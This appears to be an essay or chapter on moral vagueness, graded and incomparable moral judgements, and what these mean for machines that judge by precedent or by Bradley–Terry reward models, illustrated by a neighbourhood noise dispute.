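A machine that judges by comparing cases can reproduce the sorites argument. Suppose it gives each new party the same verdict as any party already judged that ended within a minute of it, and then stores the new verdict. The residents have accepted a party that ended at 8 pm. The machine therefore accepts one that ends at 8.01, uses that verdict to accept one that ends at 8.02, and after 420 such steps accepts one that ends at 3 am. If it had started with a verdict against the 3 am party and worked backwards,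 it would have condemned the 8 pm party.

The test for precedents blocks the first step, because a party until 8.01 is slightly worse than one until 8.00, so the earlier verdict doesn't settle it. But the host at 8.01 can still ask what harm one more minute does. A judge who gives way each time will approve later and later parties without contradicting any precedent, until she reaches one that someone has already condemned.

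Clear verdicts at both ends help, as does keeping the machine's own verdicts out of the store unless a person has reviewed them. The machine then always measures the distance to cases that people have judged, so it cannot drift a minute at a time. Neither step determines how it should judge the parties in the middle. If it must answer, it will still switch from "acceptable" to "wrong" somewhere, as the speaker in the forced march does.

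### The first verdict

The order in which cases arrive also matters. One close vote can leave two streets with different rules, even if their residents hold exactly the same views. Suppose the first dispute on each street is about a midnight party on a weekday with one complaint, and one street narrowly accepts it while the other narrowly condemns it. The first street must then accept any weekday party held before midnight with at most one complaint, and the second must condemn any held after midnight with at least one.

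Horty's account of the law makes this less troubling. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons case by case, and he justifies the practice partly by the need for coordination. If a midnight party really is borderline, neither street's verdict is a mistake, and hosts on each street can plan around its first verdict just as they could around the residents' agreement to stop at midnight.

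This defence requires that the first case was borderline and that the people affected may settle it as they choose. The residents of a street may settle a case about noise this way, but Cheryl could not settle one about an abortion like this. The defence also fails if the first verdict was plainly wrong. If the residents condemned the first party because they disliked the host's religion, every later verdict that follows from it is unjust too. Courts can overrule a bad precedent, but only if someone notices it and brings another case.

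A machine could check its precedents by judging them again. Yao and colleagues tried this with a store in which they had reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions. Either the same model or a second one decided each retrieved case again from its facts, and the new answer replaced the stored one. They had hoped to remove at least 70% of the shift in new judgements caused by the wrong records, but on their planned measure the checks removed only an estimated 31% to 50%, with wide uncertainty. An additional analysis that counted only the effect of the reversed decisions was more favourable. The checking models also made errors of their own, which then influenced new decisions. The cases in this store were meant to be clear, and errors would probably be more common if the stored cases were close calls.

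## Can right and wrong come in degrees?

A judge who compares the midnight party with clear cases may find it about as close to the acceptable ones as to the wrong ones. She might then try to say how wrong the party is instead of choosing between "acceptable" and "wrong". A machine could do the same by giving a score such as 0.6 on a scale from 0 ("not wrong") to 1 ("wrong"). A moral verdict given as a degree instead of a yes or no is a graded judgement, and whether it helps depends on what the number measures.

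### What a score of 0.6 might mean

A moral score could measure how serious a wrong is, how far an act is wrong rather than right, how true the sentence "it is wrong" is, how probable it is that the act is wrong, or what share of people call it wrong. All five fit on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are easy to confuse, but the same act can score differently on each.

Suppose a host has promised a friend a farewell party, and the music is loud until 3 am on a weekday. A neighbour is at home and trying to sleep, but the machine's only evidence of this is a light in the window. The scores might then be as follows (the numbers are invented).

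| What the score measures | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the wrong is | 0.05 | Murder scores 1, and a bad night's sleep is minor by comparison |
| How far the act is wrong rather than right | 0.8 | The host was keeping a promise, which counts for something |
| How true "it is wrong" is | 1 | Despite the promise, 3 am is a clear case |
| How probable it is that the act is wrong | 0.6 | The neighbour may have been away |
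| What share of people call it wrong | 0.9 | One person in ten sides with the host |

The scores for 0.8 and 1 can be consistent, because "it is blue" is still plainly true of a shirt that is mostly blue with a little white in it.

If the machine's only output is "0.6", nobody can tell what to do about it. If the number is a probability, it is worth finding out whether the neighbour was at home. If it is a degree of truth, no further fact about the party will change it. If it is a share of votes, it may be worth asking the other 40% why they disagree. If it measures seriousness on a scale where murder is 1, it means that holding the party was a very serious wrong.

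### Serious and minor wrongs

Most people think murder is worse than stealing a car, and stealing a car worse than breaking a promise to have lunch. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, explains this without claiming that wrongness comes in degrees. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall. A person is either over six feet or not, but someone who is six feet ten exceeds the limit by more than someone who is six feet one. Similarly, an act is either wrong or not, but the reasons that make it wrong can be stronger or weaker, so some wrongs are more serious than others.

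More serious wrongs call for more guilt and blame, so we can use guilt and blame to check our judgements about seriousness. The check is imperfect because we also blame people more for acting from bad motives, which may not make the act itself more wrong.

Seriousness is harder to measure when a wrong act also does some good. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The first act is more seriously wrong if only the violated duty matters (10 against 6), but the second is more seriously wrong if the difference in strength between the two duties matters (5 against 4).

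Hurka thinks the gap is the right measure for a person who should save ten people from drowning but saves only six because she wants to watch television, since she deserves some credit for the six. He is less sure about a doctor who kidnaps and kills a homeless person and uses the organs to save five patients, because the five rescues do not seem to do much to excuse the killing. For such cases, he suggests combining the two measures. If killing one person is permissible only when it saves at least twenty, then killing one to save five is as serious as failing to save twenty on the first measure and fifteen on the second, the gap. Weighting the two equally gives 17.5. He admits that a simpler view, using the gap for every kind of wrong, is also defensible.

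The choice of view affects how much the line between right and wrong matters. On the gap view, killing one person to save nineteen is only as serious as failing to save one, so a killing just over the line is barely worse than one just within it. Derek Parfit calls such a killing only "slightly wrong". On the mixed view, the same killing scores 10.5 for seriousness, so seriousness jumps as soon as the act becomes wrong. Degrees of seriousness therefore make it easier to accept a hidden line in a series of killings only if the gap view is correct.

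The seriousness of a wrong can also matter more than its probability. Hurka discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor who has three treatments for a patient. One of the first two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which. The third is safe and cures him almost entirely. Given all the facts, the third treatment is certain to be the wrong choice, because one of the others would have been better, but it is only slightly wrong. If killing the patient scores 100 for seriousness and an incomplete cure scores 1, choosing either of the first two has an expected seriousness of 50, and choosing the third has an expected seriousness of 1. A machine that minimised only its probability of acting wrongly would choose one of the first two, with a 50% chance of killing the patient.

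None of this settles the case of the midnight party, because seriousness is a measure of how bad a wrong is, and the neighbours are unsure whether the noise is wrong at all.

### Better and worse without right and wrong

Utilitarians judge acts by how much good they produce, which comes in degrees. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that they should therefore stop sorting acts into right and wrong. Suppose that well-off people must give 10% of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. In each case the difference is $5,000, which would do the same amount of good. A utilitarian has as much reason to persuade Jones to give the larger amount as to persuade Smith, even though only Smith would cross the line between wrong and right, so the line seems arbitrary.

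Norcross proposes judging only which acts are better than others, and by how much. This also answers the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. It might be best for a doctor to risk his life fighting an epidemic in a remote village, but on this view there is no further question about whether morality requires him to. The theory can still guide him, because the better an act is, the stronger the reason to do it. Similarly, someone who thinks cauliflower is healthier than pizza has a reason to choose cauliflower even if nobody has ordered her to.

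On this view, each minute of noise from the party after some point makes the evening slightly worse, and nobody has to find the minute at which the noise becomes wrong. The sorites argument about "wrong" loses its interest. But the neighbour still wants to know whether she may complain, and knowing that every minute is slightly worse than the last does not settle this. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, accepts that commands and words like "right" may be useful in practice, and proposes that their meaning depends on the context, so anyone who uses those words faces the borderline cases again.

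*The rejection of scalar consequentialism* (Lawlor 2009) mainly replies that an all-or-nothing property can legitimately be derived from one that comes in degrees, and that Norcross has not shown every threshold to be arbitrary. Hurka's example of height supports the first point, since being over six feet tall is a legitimate property. It gives less support to the second, because nobody thinks that growing from just under six feet to just over it matters in itself. *Degrees and Demands* takes an intermediate position, on which morality does make demands but sometimes makes them in degrees.

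Norcross aims his argument at consequentialists, and he thinks it has little force against duties such as keeping promises, because a promise is usually either kept or broken. But many of these duties have limits that come in degrees. In Dougherty's example, someone who has promised to be at a restaurant by seven may have to pay for a taxi, but not at any price. This raises much the same question about thresholds as a duty to give 10%.

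### Somewhat right and somewhat wrong

A different proposal keeps the words "right" and "wrong" but allows both to apply to the same act. Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, defends gradualism, the view that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. On this view, the overall moral verdict on an act can be mixed. This is a stronger claim than saying that an act has good and bad features, as *The Magic Flute* has wonderful music and a weak libretto. It is also stronger than saying that murder is worse than speeding, since both of those could be entirely wrong.

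He illustrates this with a form of consequentialism that has more than one standard. Suppose both total wellbeing and its equal distribution matter, and neither reduces to the other. Act A produces the most wellbeing but distributes it very unequally. Act C does best on equality but badly on wellbeing. Act B does fairly well by both standards but is best by neither. On this theory, all three are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. B might be right to degree 0.99, and A and C to degree 0.5.

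A defender of ordinary right and wrong could say instead that B is simply right because it is the best option overall. Hurka suggests another translation, taking Peterson's earlier talk of acts being "more right" to mean that they are less seriously wrong. The disagreement has some practical importance, because someone who chooses B has nothing to feel guilty about if it is simply right. If it is slightly wrong, or somewhat wrong as well as right, a little guilt may be fitting even though no better option was available.

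Gradualism does not require vagueness. A theory could say that an act is entirely right if none of the agent's obligations conflict, and somewhat right and somewhat wrong if they do. If there is always a definite answer to whether obligations conflict, the middle category has sharp boundaries and no sorites series. An act in that category clearly belongs there, so it is not a borderline case.

This is why gradualism may not describe the midnight party. At 11 pm, as at midnight, the host's wish to celebrate conflicts with the neighbours' wish to sleep, but a party at 11 pm may still be plainly acceptable. If the conflict alone made an act somewhat wrong, hardly any party would be entirely right. A gradualist can avoid this by requiring the conflict to be close enough, but "close enough" is vague, so the neighbours would face the same problem in deciding where the new category begins and ends.

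Peterson also hopes that mixed verdicts could soften disputes such as the one over abortion by giving opponents some common ground. They may help people who already see some merit in both sides. But someone who thinks abortion is always entirely wrong would have to give up that view to accept that it is sometimes a bit right, so for her the middle position is another view she disagrees with.

### Do people talk this way?

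Peterson's main evidence comes from how people use the words "right" and "wrong". He argues that if nearly all competent speakers sincerely and persistently say that some acts are a bit right and a bit wrong, this is a good sign that "right" and "wrong" come in degrees. He ran three online surveys, two with students taking engineering ethics at Texas A&M University (715 and 578 people) and one with 182 US citizens who had voted in the 2016 election.

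In the largest survey, participants read short cases and could judge each act right, wrong, "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree", or impossible to assess morally. The mixed answer was rare for a plain lie but common when someone broke a rule for an understandable reason.

| Case | Chose the mixed answer |
|---|---|
| A man lies about his qualifications and gets a job | 6.0% |
| A man speeds to take his spouse, who is in severe pain, to hospital | 69.3% |
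| An airline captain lies to passengers to prevent panic | 71.5% |
| A man falsely tells a colleague that he likes her webpage | 62.9% |
| A woman speeds so as not to miss a flight | 43.0% |

Only 4% of participants in this survey consistently used "right" and "wrong" as all-or-nothing words. Across the three surveys, agreement that right and wrong come in degrees averaged 5.4 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.7 to 6.2 for colours and 2.2 to 2.7 for mathematical truth.

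These are large majorities, but it is less clear what they agreed to. The statement about right and wrong also included the claim that the boundary between them is not always sharp, so a person who believed only that "wrong" is vague had a reason to agree. Peterson distinguishes this belief from gradualism. In the cases, participants who regretted the lie but thought the captain was right on balance had no answer for that view, and might have chosen the mixed one.

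Peterson considers the possibility that people meant an act was right in one respect and wrong in another. He replies that such people would have found some of his questions unclear, because the questions didn't specify a respect, and would have answered that they didn't know more often. This reply is fairly weak, because people in surveys often pick the nearest available answer instead of objecting to the question.

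The survey of voters gives more direct reason for caution. Peterson described a woman who pressures her 80-year-old father into having a COVID vaccine and misleads him about its benefits and side effects. Of the participants who chose from a list, 46.5% gave the mixed answer, compared with only 16.1% of those who wrote a few sentences of their own. A further 29% of the written answers were too unclear to classify, so the true figure may be higher, but the gap is large. Peterson suggests that the list may have helped people to express a view they already held, but it may equally have given them an easy way to avoid deciding.

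He tested his suggestion by rewording the answers for some of the other cases. Each new answer stated that there were reasons for and against the act, then gave a verdict "on balance". The share of mixed answers fell from 49.5% to 12.6% for the speeding spouse and from 55.8% to 19.5% for the captain, although the fuller wording should have helped anyone who had been struggling to express a mixed verdict. With about 90 people in each group, these drops are far too large to be due to chance.

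Many people may have used the mixed answer to say that there were reasons on both sides, and no longer needed it once the wording made this explicit. That would explain the two falls in mixed answers, but not the rise from 10.5% to 27.6% in the case of the lying jobseeker. Perhaps being told that there were reasons in favour of that lie made some people look for them. Peterson found no obvious explanation for the results and left the matter to later research.

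He also asked participants in the largest survey to rate how morally similar pairs of acts were, without using any words for degrees. He used their averages to build a map, on which the mixed cases lay between the clearly wrong act and two clearly right ones. He concedes that this also fits the view that "right" and "wrong" work like "hot" and "cold", with some wrong acts worse than others but none partly right. Averaging raises another problem, because if half the participants thought the speeding spouse was right and half thought he was wrong, his act would also land in the middle, though nobody had judged it mixed. The map could then show the share of people who condemn an act instead of how wrong each of them thinks it is.

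The surveys therefore make it likely that people are comfortable with mixed answers, but it is much less certain that these answers express gradualism. Even a perfect survey would mainly support gradualism's claim about language. In Peterson's example, people can have a clear concept of a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist. Similarly, "somewhat right and somewhat wrong" could be a meaningful description that fits no act.

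### Degrees of truth

Some philosophers and engineers assign degrees of truth to sentences instead of degrees of wrongness to acts. In fuzzy logic, these degrees can take any value from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true). "The noise is wrong" might be true to degree 0.5, which does not mean that the noise is half as bad as it could be.

The degree of a longer sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives several sets of rules, of which a common one is this:

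- "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two.
- "Not A" has the degree 1 − A.
- "If A, then B" has the degree 1 − A + B, or 1 if that sum is greater than 1.

To apply the rules to the sorites argument, take 101 parties that end at intervals of 90 seconds, from 11.15 pm to 1.45 am. Assume that "this party is permissible" is fully true of the first and fully false of the last, and that its truth falls by 0.01 at each step. If one party is permissible to degree x, the next is permissible to degree x − 0.01. The claim "if this party is permissible, so is the next" therefore has the degree

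1 − x + (x − 0.01) = 0.99.

Each of the hundred conditionals is almost completely true, but each use of one may lower the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.01. After one step, the argument guarantees only that the party is permissible to degree 0.99, and after two steps, 0.98. After a hundred steps the guaranteed degree is 0, and the party that ends at 1.45 am is not permissible at all.

This diagnosis is attractive because it explains both why the argument fails and why every step looks harmless. Tolerance, the rule that a tiny difference never matters, is true to degree 0.99, since a general claim is as true as its least true instance. Supervaluation, by contrast, makes tolerance super-false. Grim (1997), in *A Fuzzy Fairly Happy Face*, praises the fuzzy approach for this double explanation, but calls the result only "fairly" happy because working out the details raises difficulties.

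### Two half-truths that cannot both hold

One difficulty with degrees of truth is that borderline cases depend on each other. On the same evening, "wrong" is true to degree 0.5 of noise at 12.30 and to degree 0.6 of noise at 12.45. The sentence "noise is wrong at 12.30 and not wrong at 12.45" is then true to degree 0.4, because its second half has degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the whole is as true as its less true half. But the sentence should be plainly false, because later noise is worse and nobody who understands the example could condemn the noise at 12.30 and accept it at 12.45.

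Philosophers call such links between borderline cases penumbral connections. Wang's *Three-valued semantic pluralism* treats them as a problem for the traditional three-valued approach too. If both times are borderline, each with a value of one half, the impossible sentence also gets one half. Supervaluation correctly counts the sentence as false, because it is false on every admissible cut-off.

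A defender of fuzzy logic can choose a different rule for "and", such as adding the two degrees and subtracting 1, with a minimum of 0. The impossible sentence then scores 0, since 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 is below zero. But "wrong at 12.30 and wrong at 12.45" now scores only 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.1. It should score 0.5, because noise that is wrong at 12.30 must also be wrong at 12.45, so the second half adds nothing.

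No other rule that scores a combined statement using only the degrees of its parts avoids the problem. "Noise is wrong at 12.30" and "noise is not wrong at 12.30" both have the degree 0.5, so any such rule must give the repetition "wrong and wrong" the same score as the contradiction "wrong and not wrong".

Defenders can accept that a contradiction may be half true. People do sometimes say of a borderline case that "it is and it isn't". This is reasonable to say about noise at 12.30, but it is harder to apply to the pair of times, because the speaker would have to half accept that a worse noise is fine and a milder one is wrong.

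Probabilities and shares of votes do not have this problem. If half of the residents think noise is wrong at 12.30, 60% think it is wrong at 12.45, and all agree that later is worse, the share who condemn only the earlier noise is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* points out that the probability of two events together depends on more than the probability of each. A machine that combined probabilities by the fuzzy rules would make mistakes, so a designer needs to decide what a score means before deciding how to calculate with it.

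A system can use two of the meanings and still keep them separate. Lawry, an engineering mathematician, combines probabilities with an explicit category for borderline cases. A machine built on this idea could report a 70% chance that a party is borderline, a 20% chance that it is wrong and a 10% chance that it is acceptable. This is much more informative than a single score of 0.55, which mixes doubt about the facts with the vagueness of "wrong".

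### Machines that use grades

Engineers have used fuzzy methods successfully for practical tasks. *A (Basis for a) Philosophy of a Theory of Fuzzy Computation* (Syropoulos, 2016) mentions washing machines that adjust the water, energy and detergent to how dirty the clothes are. The owner can see whether a shirt comes out clean without settling whether it was dirty to degree 0.6, but there is no equally simple way to test a moral score.

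GenEth, the Andersons' program that learned a principle from ethicists' verdicts, took graded ratings of duties as input but was tested only on choosing between actions. The ethicists' agreement with the program supports its rule as a way of making that choice. It does not show that harm at level two is twice as bad as harm at level one, or that another ethicist would have assigned the same levels.

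The developers of Delphi, a system trained on everyday moral judgements, tested its grades of right and wrong and found that it predicted the direction of a change in people's judgements better than the size. But those people may have been reporting how serious an act was, how sure they were that it was wrong, or a mixture of both.

A better test would start by specifying what the score means. To check a score for seriousness, researchers could ask people which of two acts, done from the same motives, calls for more guilt. To check a probability that depends on an unknown fact, they could find out the fact. To check a predicted share of votes, they could compare it with real votes, using the methods for checking calibration. It is much harder to think of a way to test a degree of truth, or how far an act is both right and wrong, without asking people for another number.

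### False precision

Nothing about the party seems to make "it is wrong" true to degree 0.50 instead of 0.52. Someone who could not place the line between right and wrong now has to choose among a hundred numbers, and judges who agree about a case will often choose different ones. Peterson's figures of 0.99 and 0.5 for the three acts raise the same question, because the description of the acts doesn't fix how much equality is worth in wellbeing.

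The method of calculation also makes scores look more precise than they are. Suppose a machine judges a party by whether it is late (true to degree 0.6) and loud (0.7). Fuzzy logicians have three standard rules for "and". Taking the smaller number gives 0.6, multiplying the two gives 0.42, and adding them and subtracting 1 gives 0.3. Two machines using different rules could start from identical judgements and report scores on opposite sides of 0.5.

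One response is that only the order of the numbers matters, so a score of 0.6 would mean only that the party is more clearly wrong than one with 0.5. This is a sensible way to read many scores, and Gödel–Dummett logic, a version of fuzzy logic, needs only the order. But reading scores this way weakens the answer to the sorites argument. In Gödel–Dummett logic, a conditional whose second half is less true than its first is only as true as its second half. The step from a party that is permissible to degree 0.50 to one at 0.49 is then true to degree 0.49, and no longer looks nearly true. Defenders of the answer used the small size of the differences to explain why every step seems harmless, so they cannot also say that the size is meaningless.

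### More lines than before

Scores also create new boundaries. In the series of 101 parties, noise is fully permissible at 11.15 pm and less than fully permissible 90 seconds later. Higher-order vagueness seems to rule out such a sharp line between the clear cases and the others. There is another line wherever the score changes, so a theory meant to avoid one implausible boundary has a hundred. Even if the degree of truth falls smoothly instead of in steps, it first drops below 1 at an exact moment.

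These lines are easier to accept than a single line between permissible and wrong, because much less depends on them. Constantinescu objected to hidden boundaries partly because a tiny natural difference should not produce a large moral one, and a change from 0.42 to 0.43 is not a large moral difference. Degrees have this advantage at least until someone has to turn the score into an action. Then a difference of 0.01 may determine whether the machine deletes a message or leaves it alone.

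A designer can also treat the numbers as a model. The sharp boundaries then belong to the model, and nobody has to believe that morality itself changes at 11.15 pm. This is a good defence of using a score as a tool, but the designer can then no longer claim that 0.6 is the party's true degree of wrongness, and two decimal places become hard to justify. For most purposes, a machine could report that a party is "clearly acceptable", "borderline" or "clearly wrong", and report its confidence in the facts separately. The boundaries between these categories would still be too exact, but a neighbour reading the report would be less likely to mistake the categories for measurements.

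## Can two close options always be ranked?

A machine that gives every act a score can rank any two acts, because either one score is higher or the scores are equal. Many pairs of options do not seem to fit this pattern. Philosophers have argued that for some pairs, neither option is better and the two are not equal.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a host has planned a farewell party for a friend who is moving abroad. Option A is to hold it, with music until midnight. Option B is to cancel it so that the nurse next door can sleep before an early shift. Option A+ is the same party with a cake from the friend's favourite bakery. In the form that Andersson and Herlitz give in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection of essays they edited, the argument has three premises:

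1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, just as anything heavier than one of two bags of equal weight is also heavier than the other. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, but by the third premise it is not. So A and B are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

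The second premise is safe, since the cake pleases the guests and leaves the nurse no worse off. The other two depend on people's intuitions about the comparison. A host who has been torn all week would not think the cake had settled the matter. The improvement has to be small, because if the party were also the friend's last chance to see her dying father, most people would say the host should hold it.

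The simplest reply is that a ranking exists but we don't know it. Perhaps cancelling is better by more than a cake is worth, but nobody can tell. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have been hard even if the student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This rules out ignorance of ordinary facts as the explanation, but the student may still not have known how much the war effort matters compared with a mother's misery. Wang does not refute that possibility.

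Ignorance can produce the whole pattern even when two options are exactly equal. Suppose the party and cancelling are equally good, the cake adds one point of value, and people's errors in comparing such different options have a standard deviation of ten points. Then people will choose the party with the cake over cancelling about 54% of the time. They will almost always see that the cake improves the party, because the two parties are otherwise the same. With 600 votes, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so even a large survey might not reveal that the party with the cake is better than cancelling.

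Joseph Raz instead took this pattern as the mark of incomparability. He held that two options are incomparable if neither is better and some third option is, or could be, better than one but not the other. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than".

### Vague comparisons

Comparisons can be vague even when they have nothing to do with morality. Dougherty borrows an example in which Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread over his head and Bert has 1,500, all just above his ears. It seems vague which of them is balder, and adding one more hair would not settle the question.

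If "better" is vague in the same way, the party is better than cancelling on some ways of making the word precise and worse on others. The party with the cake is better than the party without it on all of them. The first and third premises are not strictly true, because it is indeterminate whether A is better than B. They still seem right because nobody can correctly assert that A is better than B.

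The philosopher John Broome thinks that all such cases are vague. His reasoning can be illustrated with a series of cases in which the party stays the same but the nurse's need grows, from a mild wish for an early night to an operation at six at which a patient's life depends on her. Holding the party is better at the start of the series, and cancelling is better at the end. Raz's view requires that in some cases in the middle, cancelling is *definitely* neither better nor worse than the party, nor equal to it, whereas on Broome's view it is only unclear which is better.

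Broome's best-known argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y has a higher standing because it might be better and X is not, and this should be enough to make Y better.

Suppose there were a stretch of cases of the kind Raz needs. As the nurse's need grew, we would leave this stretch and reach cases where it was unclear whether cancelling was better, because "better" surely has no sharp boundary there. The party would still definitely not be better in these cases. By the collapsing principle, cancelling would then definitely be better, so the cases would not be unclear. The stretch could therefore exist only if it had a sharp boundary, which is hard to believe.

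However, the principle has counterexamples. In his chapter of the 2022 volume, Broome accepts one from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers any large country to any other country for a holiday but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. For Elson, Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. This requires France to be definitely large, since otherwise it would be no better than Ireland. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result.

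Broome replies that the example is contrived and that the principle may hold in common cases. He also points out that the example contains no definite failure of ranking, because any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is equal to it. This is fair, but since the principle has exceptions, we cannot use it to prove that moral comparisons are not among them, so the argument is now suggestive at most.

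The vagueness view does not depend on this principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the view by arguing instead that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these cases. Broome also argues that vagueness explains why cancelling seems to come steadily closer to being better than the party as the nurse's need grows. It does so because cancelling becomes better on more and more precisifications. If the two options were definitely incomparable across a range of cases, it would be equally true in every case that cancelling was not better, so it is less clear what could be increasing. Broome allows that someone might explain it with more theory.

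### A fourth relation

Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law, thinks the options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She says they are on a par, which is a fourth positive relation alongside better, worse and equal. Careers in banking and interior design, for instance, may both be good in very different ways. If two options are incomparable, no positive relation holds between them.

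Chang argues for comparability using Derek Parfit's example of a novelist and a poet, neither of whom is the better writer. A terrible novelist would clearly be worse than the poet, and therefore comparable with him. A series of small improvements could make this novelist as good as the original one. Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, the original novelist and the poet are comparable too.

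This looks very much like the earlier argument about the party, which moved from 8 pm to 3 am in one-second steps. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) asks whether it is a sorites argument. Chang's premise has the form of a tolerance principle, so if "comparable" is vague, she needs a reason to trust small steps here that does not also apply to heaps.

Chang has a separate argument against vagueness. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by deciding to call him bald. But someone who arbitrarily declares banking the better career, she argues in her chapter, still leaves open the question of how the careers compare. She calls this open question "resolutional remainder".

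This is good evidence that hard comparisons are unlike baldness, but weaker evidence that they are not vague. Even if "permissible" were vague, Cheryl could not make an abortion permissible by deciding to call it that. On the epistemic account of vagueness, deciding to call Statham bald does not settle whether he is bald either. Chang replies that if a decision cannot resolve the supposed vagueness, then vagueness does not help explain why the case is hard. But vagueness could still explain why the cake makes no clear difference and why the unclear cases have no sharp boundaries.

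Evidence that would distinguish the four readings is hard to collect. If people only choose between two options, each reading is compatible with a roughly even split, both before and after a small improvement. Other questions might distinguish the readings better, though the expected answers below are inferred from the theories rather than observed.

| Reading | The party and cancelling | What would support it |
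|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal | Judges who reflect for longer converge on one order |
| Vagueness | It is unsettled which is better | People hesitate even to deny that the party is better |
| Incomparability | No positive relation holds | People firmly deny that either is better or that the two are at all close |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | People firmly deny that either is better but place them in the same league |

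Even these results would show how people think about the options, which might differ from how the options are related. If a ranking existed but nobody could ever know it, people's judgements would also fail to converge.

### One number for each option

Machines face the problem whichever reading is right. Developers commonly adjust a language model by showing people two answers and asking which is better. From these choices they fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number, and they train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. To connect the numbers to the choices, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If options i and j have the scores s(i) and s(j), the probability that a person chooses i is:

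P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If people split evenly between the party and cancelling, the two options must have the same score. If 95% prefer the party with the cake to the party without it, the cake must add ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, to the score. The party with the cake is then also 2.94 above cancelling, so the model predicts that 95% of people will choose it over cancelling. If the small-improvement argument describes the host's dilemma correctly, the true figure will be close to 50%.

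Suppose the developer collects equally many votes on all three pairs, and 95% prefer A+ to A, while the votes split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. No set of scores reproduces these results. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), scores can reproduce votes if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every closed loop of options. The paper applies this test to people who notice some features of an answer and overlook others, but the test works for any votes. Going from A+ to A, then to B and back to A+, the sum is 2.94 + 0 + 0, so these votes fail the test.

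The developer can still fit the scores that come closest. These place the party with the cake 0.66 above cancelling, and cancelling 0.66 above the plain party. The model then predicts that 79% of voters will prefer the party with the cake to the plain party, and that 66% will choose the higher-scoring option in each of the other two pairs. It understates the only clear preference in the data and predicts two preferences that the voters did not show.

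Collecting more votes will not fix this, because the model has too few scores to describe the votes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers. For 50 options, there are 1,225 probabilities but only 49 free numbers.

This failure is milder than the one that occurs when majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can match the direction of every majority if and only if there is no such cycle. There is none among the host's three options. Only one of the three pairs has a majority, and scores of 2 for the party with the cake, 1 for cancelling and 0 for the plain party agree with it. But a machine that picks the highest score will still always cancel rather than hold the plain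 party.

### What recent measurements show

A survey can find the 50–95–50 pattern even when every voter has a complete ranking, so the pattern doesn't prove that the options are incomparable. Half of the voters may firmly believe that friends come first, and the other half that sleep does. Nearly everyone then prefers the party with the cake to the one without it, but voters are still evenly split between the party with the cake and cancelling.

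This can happen with choices far simpler than moral ones. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people chose between 17 snacks. It tests whether their choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that the Bradley–Terry model implies. Under this condition, if people choose X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they choose X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the pooled data, 41.8% of the 680 possible triples of snacks violated the condition. For example, people's other choices implied that they would choose KitKat over fruit snacks more than 83.9% of the time, but they did so only 61.3% of the time. Differences between people were enough to explain all the violations.

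A developer who knows only which option won each vote cannot tell whether voters disagree with each other or are each torn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot reveal what types of voter a group contains, and that people would have to rank three or more answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also objects that people who supply preference data generally cannot say that two options are incomparable. A "tie" button would help only partly, because people may press it either when they find the options equal or when they are torn. The developer could distinguish these cases by offering a slightly improved version of one option, since only someone who found the original options equal should then have a clear preference.

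Language models' choices fail the same condition. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to say which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which joke was funnier, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

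In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single ranking with random noise could produce. They persisted when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several rankings, with one picked at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for people.

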